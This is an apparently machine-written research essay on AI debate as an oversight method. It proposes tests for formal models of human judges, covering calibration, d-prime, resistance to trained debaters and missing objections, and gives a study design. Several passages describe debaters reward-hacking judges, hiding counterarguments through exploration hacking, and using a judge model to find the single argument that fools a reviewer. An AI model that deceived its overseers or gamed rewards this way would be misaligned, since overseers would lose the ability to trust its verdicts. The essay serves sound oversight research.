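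A team could also use the model to predict which verdicts are wrong and check those more carefully. The model can make mistakes and still be useful, but it has to find more errors than a simple rule would. In 14 of the 20 conditions Elasky and colleagues reviewed, at least 70% of the AI judges' errors were approvals of wrong solutions, which suggests the simple rule of rechecking approvals. Suppose judges approve 600 of 1,000 patches and make 100 errors, 80 of them wrong approvals. A team with time to recheck 100 verdicts would find about 13 errors by picking approvals at random, so a model that finds 15 would add almost nothing.

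The most demanding use of a formal model is to compute the verdict, or the reward in training, from the judge's beliefs in individual arguments. The computed verdicts then have to be more accurate than the judge's own, and stay accurate once debaters learn what the program rewards. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (2025) proposes a suitable measure, the agent score difference, which captures how far an oversight method favours truth-telling over deception. Accuracy alone is not enough, because a program that is right in 95% of ordinary debates can still reward deception if a deceptive debater can steer debates towards the kind it gets wrong.

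### Six tests

The table gives a measure, a comparison and a failing result for each thing a model would have to show. A team should set the exact thresholds before collecting data.

| What has to hold | Measure | Comparison | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The graph matches the transcript | how often two graphs of the same debate give the same verdict | graphs that two careful people draw independently | the program agrees with people clearly less often than they agree with each other |
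| Predicted beliefs in single arguments are right for new judges | calibration and Brier score | a predictor that reads the same transcript without a graph | poor calibration, or no improvement on that predictor |
| Predicted changes in belief hold | error in the predicted change after each move | predicting no change, and predicting the average change | no smaller error than either |
| Judges tend to believe true arguments | how well belief separates true arguments from false ones | chance, and the same arguments without the debate | no better separation after the debate |
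| The results survive debaters trained to exploit the model | the measures above, and agreement between verdicts and truth, throughout training | debaters without this training | reward rises while agreement with the truth falls |
| The model allows for arguments left unsaid | accuracy of its confidence when debaters omit a known objection | similar cases with no such objection | it is as confident as if every objection had come up |

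Showing judges the graph requires only the randomised trial and a graph that matches the transcript. Using the model to predict errors requires everything on the list except resistance to trained debaters, as long as the predictions don't affect the debaters' rewards. Using it to compute those rewards requires all six.

The graph test compares verdicts instead of links because a single missed attack can reverse the verdict. Some of the judges should also draw comparison graphs, since a model of a judge's beliefs has to include the attacks that the judge sees.

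### Predicting beliefs

A model is calibrated if judges believe about 70% of the arguments to which it gives a 70% chance of being believed, and likewise for other probabilities. Calibration is not enough, because a model can achieve it by always predicting the base rate, the overall share of arguments that judges believe. If that share is 60%, always predicting 60% is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.24. *Change My View?* (2026), which forecasts whether people on the forum will change their opinions, therefore also reports a Brier skill score, the proportional improvement over predicting the base rate. A model with a Brier score of 0.18 would have a skill score of 1 − 0.18 / 0.24, or 25%.

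The argument graph's contribution to the prediction has to be shown separately. If a language model that only reads the transcript also scores 0.18, the graph has added nothing. Both predictors should be tested on new judges and new topics, since a model could do well on familiar ones by memorising them.

Good predictions about single arguments can still give a poor account of a whole debate. Suppose a predictor is right about 90% of arguments and its errors are independent. The chance that it is right about all six arguments in a line is

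0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53

To be right about all six in 90% of debates, the predictor would need an accuracy of about 98.3% on each. If the errors cluster in a few debates, it will get more than 53% of lines entirely right. The 53% is the chance that the model describes the judge correctly at every step, which matters when a team wants to know where the judge went wrong. The accuracy of its verdicts may be higher, because a program can compute the right verdict from some wrong beliefs.

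Changes in belief need a separate test, because a model could predict final beliefs well from starting beliefs alone. Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, provide a useful baseline that doesn't use an argument graph. They had 1,035 people ask GPT-4o for everyday advice and rate a related belief from 0 to 100 before and after. In some conversations, GPT-4o had a hidden aim, such as selling something. Four language models then predicted each person's final belief from the conversation and the starting belief.

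When the models had no other information about the person, their predicted changes correlated with the actual changes at 0.38 to 0.46. The typical error (the root mean square) was 20 to 22 points, and the actual changes had a standard deviation of about 22, so predicting the average change for everyone would have done about as well as the worst of the four models. The best model reduced the squared error by roughly a sixth compared with that baseline.

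Another baseline is how well language models predict which single arguments a person finds convincing. Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, had 391 people read three Reddit comments on each of three topics and rank them by how convincing they were. Six language models, each imitating one participant at a time, ranked the same comments. The average correlation with the person's own ranking was between −0.04 and 0.02. People also left their views unchanged more often than the models did, so the comparisons should include a baseline that always predicts no change.

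A model based on argument graphs makes a more specific prediction than either baseline, because it predicts how far the reply E will restore belief in A. Researchers can test this by leaving out E for a random half of the judges. If belief in A recovers just as much without E, the model's explanation is wrong even if its predictions were accurate.

### Separating true arguments from false ones

A formal model could describe a judge's beliefs perfectly even if most of those beliefs were false. Testing for this requires experts who check each argument without seeing the judges' ratings. The experts must check what the argument implies as well as what it states, since an outdated log may accurately show that tests ran but wrongly imply that they ran on the current version.

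*Can We Trust the Judge?*, a proposal for studying judges in AI debate, suggests a measure from psychology called d′ ("d-prime"):

d′ = z(share of true arguments believed) − z(share of false arguments believed)

Here z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, and a d′ of 0 means the judge cannot tell true from false. Suppose that without the debate, judges believe 60% of the true arguments and 50% of the false ones, which gives a d′ of 0.25. After the debate, they believe 80% of the true ones and 70% of the false ones. They accept more true arguments, but d′ has risen only to 0.32, so the debate has mostly made them more credulous. If belief in the false arguments had instead fallen to 40%, d′ would be 1.09.

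### Debaters that search for mistakes

Carro and colleagues acknowledge that their results concern average-case reliability, because their debaters defended assigned statements. A debater trained to win looks for the worst case. Suppose one argument in 100 wrongly persuades a judge, and a debater tries 300 arguments whose effects are independent. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

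Making the judge a hundred times more reliable lowers this to 3%, but 30,000 attempts bring it back to 95%. A debater that practises against a program can easily make that many attempts. The calculation assumes that the debater can tell which attempts work, and a reward provides that information.

So a team has to train debaters against the model, for at least as long as the debaters it intends to use, and keep measuring. A short search may miss what a longer one finds. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* tracks a suitable measure, the Matthews correlation coefficient between the judge's verdicts and the truth. It is 1 when every verdict is right and about 0 when verdicts are unrelated to the truth. A judge that approves nearly everything can have high accuracy if most solutions are right, but its coefficient would be close to 0. If the coefficient falls while the debaters'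 reward rises, the debaters are hacking the judge, as they did in several of the training experiments.

### Objections that nobody raised

An objection may be missing because no debater thought of it or because a debater hid it. Buhl and colleagues add a third possibility, exploration hacking, in which a system avoids trying certain strategies in training so that training won't reinforce them. For example, a debater might never use some good counterarguments, to keep people from learning about them.

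No model can read a missing objection off a transcript that doesn't contain it. It can, however, allow for how often objections go missing. Researchers could plant a decisive flaw, such as a stale log, in half of a set of otherwise sound patches, and make sure that both debaters have the file that reveals it. Suppose the debaters fail to mention the flaw in 20% of the flawed cases. Among debates in which nobody mentions a flaw, the share of flawed patches is then

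(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5) ≈ 17%

A model that assigns 95% confidence to those patches fails the test, while one that assigns 83% passes, at least for flaws like the planted ones. Debaters may hide a flaw more often when they have more to gain, so the rate should be measured on debaters with the same incentives as the debaters in use.

Some omissions leave the verdict correct but change what else the judge learns, as in the bridge example from Holland and colleagues. To detect this, researchers would have to ask judges about related matters and compare their answers with those of people who saw more of the evidence.

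### A study that researchers could run now

Much of this needs only a modest addition to an existing experiment. Carro and colleagues have published their data and code, including material for 200 debates on 100 pairs of statements. Based on their statistical planning, they needed at least 200 participants. They recruited about 500, and a new study with 500 people could work as follows.

1. Researchers choose 20 debates, two on each topic. For each debate, two people independently pick out the main arguments and mark the attacks, then agree on six arguments to study. Experts check whether each argument is true and relevant.
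2. Four hundred judges choose a statement and give their confidence, read one debate, and answer again. Half of them, chosen at random, also rate how likely each of the six arguments is to be sound, once when it appears and again at the end. They then mark which arguments they think count against which.
3. In each half, a random half of the judges read a version without one of the replies from the last round.
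4. Another 100 people rate the six arguments without reading the debate.
5. Researchers fit a graph-based model and a predictor without a graph on the debates about five topics, fix both, and test them on the other five.

The 200 judges who rate arguments would provide 1,200 final ratings, though ratings by the same person or of the same argument are not independent. If beliefs have a standard deviation of 30 points on a scale of 0 to 100, comparing 100 judges who saw the reply with 100 who didn't would probably detect an effect of 12 points. In the first experiment on answered objections, the reply raised the average rating by a fifth of the scale. The study is less suited to showing whether rating the arguments changes the verdict, because with 200 judges in each group, the margin of error on a difference in accuracy is about 10 percentage points.

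*Can We Trust the Judge?* already proposes having judges rate the truth of each sub-claim and state their confidence before choosing a winner. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues observe in *A Data Blueprint for Adjudicating AI Debate* that existing datasets rarely record the dialogue, the evidence and the judges' reasons together. Also recording which arguments each judge thinks attack which others would let researchers distinguish a judge who doubts a reply from one who doesn't recognise it as a reply.

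A later study could reword individual arguments without changing their meaning and check whether the verdicts change. *Cognitive Science*, a list of research priorities from the UK AI Security Institute, calls for experiments on how small changes affect human oversight, because several protocols assume the effects are small. Tests against trained debaters would also have to come later, since this study uses fixed transcripts.

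### A model of the judge is also a guide to fooling the judge

A model that predicts which false arguments a reviewer will accept would help a dishonest debater as well as an overseer. The debater could test its 300 arguments on the model and show the reviewer only the one that works, so nobody would see the 299 failures. *Can We Trust the Judge?* proposes using the same data about human psychology for both purposes, to train one debater to exploit people's biases and to train a system to flag such exploitation.

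Keeping the model secret could make it harder for debaters to exploit. This works best if the team uses the model only to choose which verdicts to recheck. If the model computes the reward, debaters can learn its weaknesses from the rewards without ever seeing it, which is another reason to keep such a model out of training.

Defenders of these models can also argue that debaters will learn to predict judges anyway, since training rewards them for it. If overseers refused to build a model, only they would then lack one. This is a good argument for building a model but not for publishing it, because a published model would save a dishonest debater much of the work of learning to predict judges.

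Overseers could use the model to remove weaknesses before debaters find them, for example by sending certain questions to other judges. But a debater needs only one serious weakness, so overseers have to find them all, and each repair may create new ones. They can at least avoid collecting information that helps a manipulator more than it helps them. Shen and colleagues found that personal profiles did not consistently improve predictions of belief change. Pohl and colleagues found no consistent benefit from demographic and personality data, though their simulations did need each person's actual starting view. A model of reviewers could probably leave out their age and personality with little loss of accuracy.

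Researchers can measure whether the formal model helps the overseers more than the debaters. They could train some debaters with access to the model and others without it, let the overseers use it in both cases, and compare the rates of wrong verdicts with the rate in debates where neither side has it. If wrong verdicts are more common when both sides have the model than when neither does, the overseers should build it only if they can keep it from the debaters.
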